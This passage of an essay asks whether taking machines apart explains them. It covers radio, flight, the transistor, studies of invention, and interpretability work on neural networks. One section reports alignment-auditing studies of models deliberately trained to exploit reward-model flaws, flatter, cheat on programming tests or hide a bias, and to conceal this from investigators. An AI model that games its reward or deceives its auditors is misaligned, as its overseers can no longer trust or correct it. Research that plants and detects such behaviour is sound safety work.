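where C is the most bits per second that a channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A channel 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits a second. Like Carnot's limit on engines, this is a theory of the class, and it applies to telephone wires as well as radio. It does not explain why a spark in one place should affect a wire in another.

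The theory of electromagnetism explains how radio works, and it came before radio. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell deduced from his equations that electric and magnetic disturbances travel as waves. Laboratory measurements of electricity and magnetism implied a speed of about 311,000 kilometres a second, close to the 315,000 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Between 1886 and 1888 Heinrich Hertz tested the theory. He made sparks jump across a gap and saw smaller sparks in a separate loop of wire. Guglielmo Marconi learned of Hertz's work in 1894 and demonstrated a wireless telegraph in Britain two years later.

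In some parts of radio, practice still came before theory. Marconi detected his early signals with a coherer, a tube of metal filings that suddenly conducts when a radio wave arrives, and nobody could properly explain why it did. In 1901 he reported a signal across the Atlantic, although physicists expected the waves to travel out into space rather than follow the Earth's curve. A year later Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed that an electrically conducting layer high in the atmosphere sends the waves back down.

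The telescope is a poor example for LeCun too. Craftsmen were making spectacles by about 1300 without a good theory of lenses, but scholars had been studying refraction since antiquity. In 1604, four years before the first known telescopes, Johannes Kepler published a theory of how the eye forms an image. In 1611 he extended it to explain telescopes and proposed a design with two convex lenses, which shows more of the sky at once. So astronomers did not use telescopes for long before someone understood them, unless understanding them requires a theory of what light is as well as where it goes.

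Alan Turing described a general-purpose computing machine in 1936 to settle a question in logic, about a decade before engineers built electronic ones.

### Flight

The airplane fits LeCun's claim better. When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, they had no theory of how a wing produces lift. They did have a formula for calculating it:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S is the wing's area in square feet, and V is the speed in miles per hour. C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. The accepted value of k was 0.005, which engineers attributed to John Smeaton, who had also refined Newcomen's engine. The Wrights used this value and had to correct it, as Sharp notes in *Steam engine*.

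The Wright brothers' 1901 glider, with a wing area of 290 square feet, produced much less lift than they had calculated. They concluded from its performance that the pressure coefficient k was nearer 0.0033 than the accepted 0.005. If the lift coefficient C is 0.5, the old value of k predicts 290 pounds of lift at 20 miles per hour. The new value predicts only 191 pounds, which is less than the combined weight of the glider and its pilot, about 240 pounds.

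That autumn the Wrights built a wind tunnel, a six-foot wooden box with a fan, and tested some 200 small wing shapes in it. They measured their own values for C and found that long, narrow wings work better than short, wide ones. Their 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings and flew much better. The Wrights made this progress by inspection, although they mostly inspected models.

The theory of lift was developing at about the same time. In Germany, Wilhelm Kutta calculated the lift of a curved plate in 1902, after Otto Lilienthal's glider flights had drawn attention to the problem. Nikolai Joukowski, in Russia, proved a more general result in 1906. For each metre of a long wing,

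lift = density × speed × circulation

Circulation measures how much faster the air moves over the top of the wing than underneath. To calculate it, you go around the wing in a loop, multiply the length of each stretch by the speed of the air along it, and add up the results, subtracting those where the air moves against you. If a wing measures 2 metres from front to back, and the air passes it at 55 metres a second above and 45 below, the circulation is (55 − 45) × 2, or 20. The lift on each metre of wing is the density of the air times the wing's speed times the circulation. Air has a density of about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, so at 50 metres a second the lift is 1.2 × 50 × 20, or 1,200 newtons per metre, and ten metres of this wing could hold up about 1.2 tonnes.

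The concept of circulation predates airplanes. William Thomson, who had helped to found thermodynamics, defined it in the 1860s, when he hoped to explain atoms as tiny vortices. In 1877 Lord Rayleigh used the same mathematics to explain why a spinning tennis ball swerves.

Kutta and Joukowski still could not explain how circulation starts, because their theory assumed a fluid without friction, in which it cannot start. They chose the amount of circulation that would let the air leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer, provided the physical reason. He proposed in 1904 that friction matters mainly in a thin boundary layer next to a surface, and that engineers can ignore it elsewhere. When a wing starts to move, this layer separates at the rear edge and rolls up into a vortex, which leaves an opposite circulation around the wing. Prandtl had first encountered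 air separating from a wall while improving factory equipment that sucked away wood shavings.

By the end of the First World War, Prandtl's group in Göttingen could also explain why the Wrights had done well with long, narrow wings. Air flows around the wingtips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above. This flow leaves a trail of vortices, and the engine has to supply their energy. At the same value of C, doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its width halves this part of the drag.

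British experts resisted the circulation theory for more than a decade, although the English engineer Frederick Lanchester had published a version of it in 1907. In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), the sociologist David Bloor attributes this largely to their training. Many had studied mathematical physics at Cambridge. They objected that real air has friction, and wanted to derive lift from the full equations for a viscous fluid, which nobody could solve. Prandtl and his colleagues belonged to a tradition of technical mechanics and would accept a false simplification if it gave engineers the right answers. If Bloor is right, the British were slower because they had stricter standards for theory. British companies still built good fighter airplanes during the war.

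Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, shows how engineers managed when theory was not accurate enough. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), he describes the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford in 1916. They changed one feature of a propeller's shape at a time and measured its performance in a wind tunnel. Vincenti traces this method back to Smeaton's experiments on waterwheels. The tests produced empirical laws that airplane designers could use to choose a propeller, and for that purpose the laws were more useful than an elegant explanation.

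Flight is therefore a mixed case. The problem arose with gliders, and experimenters made many of the decisive measurements on model wings, but the central concept came from outside theory.

### The transistor

LeCun did not mention the transistor, which owes much more to earlier theory. In 1928 Felix Bloch applied the new quantum mechanics to electrons in crystals. Three years later Alan Wilson used Bloch's work to explain semiconductors, materials that conduct better than insulators but worse than metals. Electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain bands. In a semiconductor the gap between a full band and the next empty one is small, so heat or a few impurities can provide enough mobile charges to carry a current.

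After the Second World War, a group at Bell Labs tried to use this theory to build an amplifier out of solid material. William Shockley's first design should have worked but didn't. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior. While investigating this, he and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947, though it worked in a different way from the one they had intended. Shockley soon used the theory to design a different type, which his colleagues built in 1950.

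Even with the transistor, some practical use came before theory. Radio listeners had used crystals as detectors since the early 1900s without knowing how they worked. But the transistor's inventors knew in advance what sort of material to use and roughly what the electrons in it would do.

### Hindsight and TRACES

Counting many inventions ought to be more reliable than choosing a few. In the 1960s the US Defense Department tried this with 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris missile, a howitzer and a transport airplane. In *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), teams of specialists looked for what was new in each system compared with its predecessor. They traced each novelty back to "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work of testing it. They documented 710 events and classified 91 per cent as technology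 and 9 per cent as science. Only two events, about 0.3 per cent, came from undirected science, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

Scientists objected strongly to Hindsight. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported that even officials who wanted to copy Hindsight's method doubted that the study had much direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general.

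The investigators considered only work done since 1945 and left out whatever a new system shared with the old one. These rules excluded nearly all of classical physics and early quantum theory. The investigators acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing the quantum theory of solids. They counted every event equally, so the transistor had the same weight as a new manufacturing technique.

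The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for a study that looked much further back, in places to the 1850s. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules. The history of ferrites, which engineers used in computer memories, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70 per cent of the events were "non-mission" research, which scientists had done for the sake of knowledge and without special regard for its use.

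The time window, which many people blame for the disagreement between the two studies, explains only part of it. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, 70 were non-mission, and about 70 per cent of those took place more than 20 years before the innovation, so a 20-year limit would remove about 49 of them. Even if the limit removed none of the other 30 events, non-mission research would still account for 21 of the remaining 51, or 41 per cent. Hindsight's figure for undirected science was less than one per cent.

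The rest of the difference must come from the choice of inventions and the definitions. Hindsight covered improvements to military systems, while TRACES covered novel civilian technologies and stopped counting events once each technology had appeared. The two studies also defined disinterested research differently, and each TRACES team classified its own events. Scientists' motives are hard to judge decades later, and each agency's result supported its own way of funding research.

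Both studies were about the origins of inventions, not explanations. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also observed that the recent science that proved useful was often a "mop-up" effort to explain a technology that engineers were already using with some success, without knowing in detail how or why it worked. For example, noisy torpedo propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and designers used the results to make quieter propellers. This supports LeCun's view that practical importance attracts theorists, at least in military research.

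### Medicine

The American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps doubted that lessons from weapons applied to medicine, and published their own count in 1976. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes their method. About 40 physicians suggested important advances in heart and lung medicine, and 40 to 50 specialists voted for the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With consultants' help, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required and selected 529 key articles. They classified 62 per cent of the articles as basic research and found that 41 per cent had no clinical aim.

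The two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason. Vane's work on aspirin would qualify. Since only 41 per cent of the articles had no clinical aim, at least 21 per cent must have been basic research with a clinical aim. Anyone who cites the 62 per cent as evidence for outside theory is therefore including many people who studied a disease or a drug directly.

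Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies but couldn't, because they had no systematic way to decide which knowledge was essential. For example, doctors knew for years that giving steroids to women in premature labour helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became widespread only after researchers combined the results of several trials. So the statistical method for combining trials was also essential, and presumably so was the mathematics behind it.

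Grant and colleagues switched to a more mechanical method. They surveyed doctors, nurses and other staff to find the leading advances, and chose five to study, including mechanical ventilation and ultrasound. For each one, they collected recent papers, then the papers those cited most often, and so on for four generations. By this count, only between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic. They warn against reading too much into these figures. Four generations of citations reached back only about 17 years, so the method would miss much of the older science, as Hindsight did. They had also studied a different field of medicine and used a different definition of basic research, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between 62 and 21 per cent is due to any one change.

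### Patents and papers

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones published a far larger count, based on 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They traced chains of citations, so a patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their main findings that 61 per cent of patents link back to an article and 80 per cent of cited articles link forward to a patent.

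These figures are good evidence that science and invention are closely connected, but they don't show which one explained the other. An inventor might cite an article because it supplied the idea, or because it reported measurements of a similar device. Patent citations also serve a legal purpose, to show how an invention differs from what already existed, so inventors have little reason to cite a textbook theory that everyone uses. Many useful things are never patented. And the 80 per cent excludes articles that nobody cited, which are the least likely to have led to an invention.

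### What a fair sample would need

A fairer study would choose its artifacts before looking into their histories, for example by taking every drug approved in a particular decade or every thousandth patent. It would then include things that work but that nobody has properly explained. Lithium, which psychiatrists have used against mania since 1949, is one example. Paracetamol is another, since pharmacologists still disagree about how it relieves pain. Leaving such cases out makes it look as if everything that works is eventually explained.

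A fair set of examples would also have to include theories that failed. Historians of flight remember Kutta and Joukowski, but Rayleigh had an earlier theory of lift that predicted far too little of it. Thomson's theory that atoms are vortices was also wrong, but the mathematics he developed for it turned out to describe wings, which shows how hard it is to decide when a theory has failed.

Two teams should trace the same cases independently to see whether they agree. Hindsight's investigators did this for one torpedo. One team studied almost 40 per cent more events than the other, but its list included about 90 per cent of the other team's, and the two sets had similar patterns of funding and cost. This is fairly reassuring about the tracing, although both teams used the same definitions and time limit.

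Finally, someone would have to record the attempts that failed. Suppose 300 groups try to explain devices by inspecting them and 30 succeed, while 50 groups start from outside theory and 10 succeed. Inspection would account for three-quarters of the explanations, even though a group that started from theory would have been twice as likely to succeed. Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps all worked backwards from successes, so none could calculate a success rate. Hindsight's investigators considered studying failures but found them too difficult to define. The Navaho missile, for instance, never entered service, yet it was one of their richest sources of useful technology.

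## Does taking a machine apart work when the answer is already known?

We can't tell from the history of engines and drugs how often inspection leads people to a wrong answer, because the investigators usually had no right answer to compare theirs with. One way to find out is to inspect a machine that somebody already understands. Researchers have done this with a computer chip and with neural networks, and one biologist imagined doing it with a radio.

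### Lazebnik's radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) followed a mathematics teacher's advice to his pupils to test a method on a problem they could already solve. He imagined how his fellow biologists would try to repair his broken transistor radio, which had about a hundred components.

The biologists would buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove them one at a time. One would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead. The two sides would argue until someone noticed a switch that determines which part is needed. An engineer would probably recognise the two objects as aerials for different wavebands.

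A full catalogue of parts would help if one of them had visibly burned out. But some parts of a radio are adjustable, and a badly adjusted part can look the same as a good one and have the same connections. For example, a coil and a capacitor select a station at the frequency

f = 1/(2π√(LC))

where L is the coil's inductance and C the capacitance. With 200 microhenries and 127 picofarads, the radio receives stations at about 1,000 kilohertz. If someone sets the capacitor to four times that value, the frequency drops to 500 kilohertz and the station disappears, although every part is present and working.

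Lazebnik thought engineers could fix the radio because they share a formal language. A circuit diagram has a standard symbol for each component and gives its value, so an engineer can spot an amplifier in an unfamiliar device and calculate what it should do. Biologists tend to draw the protein they study in the middle of a page, with arrows to everything it affects, and they can rarely calculate anything from the drawing.

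This is a good argument for measuring quantities as well as listing parts, but engineers had an advantage that Lazebnik overlooks. They developed their language while designing radios. Biologists and people who study neural networks have to work out what the symbols should stand for.

### A chip that plays Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar experiment for real on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Hobbyists had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The hobbyists' simulation of the chip could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and Jonas and Kording could record or disable any transistor in it.

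Engineering students learn how such a processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores on the chip. The arithmetic unit does this with adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead researchers towards this description.

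In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add, whichever game is running. If Donkey Kong happens to be the only game that carries a digit while starting up, a fault in the carrying circuit will stop Donkey Kong alone. A neuroscientist might then mistake the transistors in that circuit for "Donkey Kong transistors", though testing a different set of games would produce a different list.

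Neuroscientists also look for what makes a cell respond. Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting it. The switching and the brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

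Analysing the wiring worked somewhat better. A program that sorted transistors by their connections identified groups that store information and groups that control the registers. It did not show what the groups compute together, and the "types" it seemed to find were misleading because the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

The average activity of each region of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The test correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the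 signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those were real discoveries, but they don't show that the chip follows a list of instructions.

The hobbyists' wiring diagram was complete enough to run the games, so in one sense inspection had already fully succeeded. Anyone could use the diagram to predict what the chip would do next without understanding why. Similarly, anyone who has a neural network's weights can predict its output without understanding why the network produces it.

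### Was the chip a fair test?

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) replied that the methods failed because Jonas and Kording had used them without a hypothesis. Nobody was playing the games, and the recordings covered ten seconds of each. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the gameplay, including how the figures move, what earns points and how the game responds to the joystick. She could then ask which parts of the chip produce that behavior.

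Jonas and Kording largely agree that a theory would have helped. But studying Donkey Kong might not have been the best way to find one. The same chip can run any program written for it, so someone who studied Donkey Kong carefully would learn mainly about the program on the cartridge, and might never suspect that the chip carries out instructions one by one.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between the chip and a brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). In a brain, he said, the software is the hardware, because learning changes the connections. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Jonas and Kording had expected most of the differences to make the chip easier to understand, because it is tiny,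 it behaves the same way every time, and they had complete access to it.

Sejnowski's objection matters for AI because a trained neural network, like a brain and unlike the 6502, stores what it has learned in connections that nobody designed. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore proposed artificial networks as a better test of neuroscience's methods.

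Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, did this with a small network that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 hardly affected the score. But cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, so the network played worse with the neuron faulty than with it removed.

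Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed neurons in many combinations and used the Shapley value, which is the average amount a part adds to the score across every possible order of assembling the network. Suppose either of two parts is enough to score 100 points. Removing just one changes nothing, so testing parts singly would make both look useless. But when the network is assembled, whichever of the two goes in first adds 100 points and the other adds none, so each is worth 50 on average. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 parts have over a million, so they used a sample. Their network had evolved, so they had no design to check the result against. They could show that removing single parts gave a different answer from removing combinations and had missed important interactions.

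### Networks with a known program

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) found a way to build a network whose workings they already knew. Their compiler, Tracr, translates instructions written by people into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models.

One program reads a string of letters and calculates, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. When the program is compiled into a network, one layer marks each letter as an x or not, and the next layer averages the marks. An investigator given only the weights should be able to discover these two steps, and anyone can check the investigator's answer against the original program.

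However, compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the weights in these networks are zero and that each quantity is represented in its own space, whereas ordinary networks often represent many features in the same space. A method could do well on Tracr's networks and still fail on ordinary ones.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 networks to follow known programs. Suppose a program triples a number and then adds 2, so that an input of 1 gives 3 and then 5. If someone replaces the 3 with the 12 that an input of 4 would have produced, the program returns 14. During training, the researchers made the same swap inside the network, in the part they had assigned to tripling, and adjusted the weights until the network also gave 14. They also swapped activity in parts with no assigned job, and trained the network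 to still give 5. Without this second rule, the unassigned parts could help compute the answer.

They used 16 of these networks, and one based on a circuit from an ordinary language model, to compare ways of finding circuits automatically. One successful method, ACDC, tests each connection by removing it and keeps those that make a difference. A method that needs less computation, because it only estimates the effect of each removal, did poorly, but an improved version came close to ACDC. Earlier comparisons on ordinary networks had been much less conclusive because nobody knew the true circuits.

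These networks have more natural-looking weights than Tracr's, but each still performs only one task. The training also forces every step of the program into a particular place, which suits methods that look for computations in particular places. Ordinary networks may not be organized this way.

### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a harder test on a large language model. They trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing of this then investigated the model.

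Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. This is encouraging for inspection, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws.

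A team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of people in *AuditBench*. They planted behaviours in 56 versions of a language model and trained the models not to confess. The 14 behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and cheating on programming tests. The agent investigated each model repeatedly with different tools and could make ten guesses each time, which is generous.

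With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another AI to write the beginnings of many texts, which the model then completed. Tools that looked inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

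Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. In one of the models biased against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with text completion. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features related to programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about code and never guessed that the model was cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that how they set up a tool for the agent mattered as much as the tool itself, though they think the setup may matter less as agents become more capable.

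In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated what inspecting a model reveals from what the model's own explanations reveal. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each using one to four of ten facts. A rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low and the risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

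When the models gave accurate explanations of their answers, asking the models worked at least as well as any tool for looking inside them. When they gave false explanations or none, the best tools, which estimate how much the answer would change if each fact changed slightly, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the less successful tools mostly reflected the facts in the question, which the investigator could already see.

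They also derived a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that the tool adds about the answer beyond what the investigator already has. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. Reading millions of numbers inside a model doesn't help if they only repeat what the investigator could have learned by asking.

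### When inspection finds the mechanism

Investigators do much better when they have some idea of what to look for. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could locate sounds using nerve pathways of different lengths and cells that fire only when signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the two signals meet at a cell whose path from the left ear is 100 microseconds slower than its path from the right. The cell that fires therefore indicates the direction. Researchers later searched the owl's brain for such a circuit and largely confirmed the idea. Gerbils turned out to use a different method, so researchers still had to inspect each animal, even with a hypothesis to guide them.

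Interventions also have to separate one computation from another. Starting a video game uses much of a processor, so if the game fails to start after a part is removed, we learn little about what that part does. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled the code, for example by making the chip repeat a single sum. Swapping one intermediate value for another, as Gupta and colleagues did, is even more precise, because a correct account of the network predicts the exact output.

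That kind of prediction is also the best available way to score an explanation of an ordinary network, which comes with no program to check the explanation against. The prediction shows that looking inside helped only if it is better than one that someone could have made from the network's answers alone.

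## What taking neural networks apart has explained

Interpretability researchers have fully explained some very small networks and parts of a few large ones. Their most complete explanation is of a network that only adds two numbers. Nobody had built a known method into it, so they had to work out both what it was doing and how to check their explanation.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the hand passes zero once and stops at 37. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on sums of this kind. A network would quickly learn the sums in its training data but fail on others, and then, long afterwards, suddenly get the others right too. The researchers called this grokking.

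In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it could add the remaining pairs as well. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the network.

They found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. In the simplest version, each step from one number to the next is 1/113 of a full turn, or about 3.19°, which puts 100 at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is a full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37. The network does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step is 14 times as large, about 44.6°, so the numbers go round the circle 14 times.

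The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

If x is 30° and y is 60°, the right-hand side is 0.87 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.87, or 0, which is the cosine of 90°. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c at each frequency:

score = cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the size of an hour at that frequency. The right answer always scores 1. A wrong answer can come close at one frequency, so the network adds up the scores from all five. For 100 + 50, three of the possible answers score as follows:

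| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 45 looks almost as good as 37, because it is eight steps further on and eight steps of 44.6° make nearly a full turn. The other frequencies together rule out 45. The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

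Waves in the weights were only suggestive evidence, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula that used a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3 per cent. The error grew much larger when they removed any of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70 per cent when they kept only those five. When they deleted only the part of the neurons' activity that carried the five frequencies to the output, the error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

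Once the researchers knew the circuit, they could watch it form. The network spent its first 1,400 passes memorising. The wave circuit then grew until about pass 9,400, although the network was still failing on new sums. Its performance on new sums improved suddenly only after that, as it shed its memorised answers. The training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. This favours the wave circuit, which can do the job with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

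This passes the fourth test for an explanation, since it revealed a gradual change that the network's answers did not show. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come, and they noted that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Why training favours waves

A network could add modulo 113 in other ways, and knowing the circuit doesn't explain why training keeps producing this one. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) answer that question using the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. In the table, 37 scores 3.6 higher than 45, so the margin is 3.6. Larger weights make every gap larger, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed and uses the smallest gap across all possible sums.

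In 2019 theorists proved that, if training penalises large weights very slightly, the best solutions have the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues worked out these solutions for a simplified network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. If the network has enough units (448 for addition modulo 113), every largest-margin solution assigns each unit a single frequency. Solutions without this pattern have smaller margins. When Morwani and colleagues trained such networks, the weights matched the prediction.

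The match with the original network is weaker. According to the proof, all 56 frequencies for 113 should appear, but Nanda's transformer used five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple networks use all the frequencies while transformers use far fewer, and that different training settings can produce different circuits.

The proof also describes where training should end up, but not how it gets there. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of that process for networks with two layers. Each neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output grows exponentially faster than the rest, until it is the only one left. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025)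 derives the same waves from a different theory of training, and cites other derivations that start from symmetry or from a preference for simple solutions.

This is the clearest case in AI of inspection giving theorists a problem to solve. Before Nanda's results gave them something exact to derive, theorists had used margins mainly to study why networks do well on new examples, and had rarely tried to derive exactly what a trained network contains.

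But the researchers who took the network apart also needed outside theory. They found the waves using mathematics that Joseph Fourier developed in the early nineteenth century to describe how heat spreads through solids. Without the right mathematics, researchers can misread a network. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but when researchers looked for waves there, they found a jumble of all frequencies and suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the jumble appeared because they had put the numbers in the wrong order.

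For example, the successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, you add their places in this list, second and third, and look up the fifth entry. It is 5, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. This turns multiplication into addition, and when the numbers are arranged by powers, the network's weights show a few clean waves. The data had been available from the start, but it looked like noise until someone analysed it with the right piece of number theory.

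### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows in advance what mathematics a language model uses, or even what its parts are. Many of its neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activity.

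A model could record three concepts in two numbers by using the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. If the numbers are −0.5 and 0.87, the second concept is present. When all three are present, the pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are, so this works only if few concepts are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the longer list of concepts:

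1. Researchers run text through the model and record its activity at one place, perhaps as 512 numbers for each word.
2. They train a second network to turn those 512 numbers into several thousand feature strengths, and then to rebuild the original 512 from them.
3. They penalise it for mistakes in the rebuilt numbers and for the total strength of the features, which keeps nearly all of the features at zero for any one word.
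4. They read the texts that activate each feature and give it a label.

The penalty on total strength is needed because many recipes can rebuild the same activity. In the small example, strengths of 0, 1 and 0 produce the pair (−0.5, 0.87), and so do strengths of 1, 2 and 1. Their totals are 1 and 4, so the penalty steers training towards the first recipe, which uses a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and extracted over 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including some for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and legal language.

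### Tracing an answer through a production model

An autoencoder produces a list of parts but doesn't show how they work together. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They drew what they call an attribution graph for one prompt at a time:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features. An autoencoder rebuilds the activity it receives, but this substitute has to reproduce what the neurons compute from it.
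2. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the substitute differed from the original. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They deleted whatever contributed little and grouped related features by hand.
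5. They tested the resulting diagram on the original model, by suppressing or swapping groups of features.

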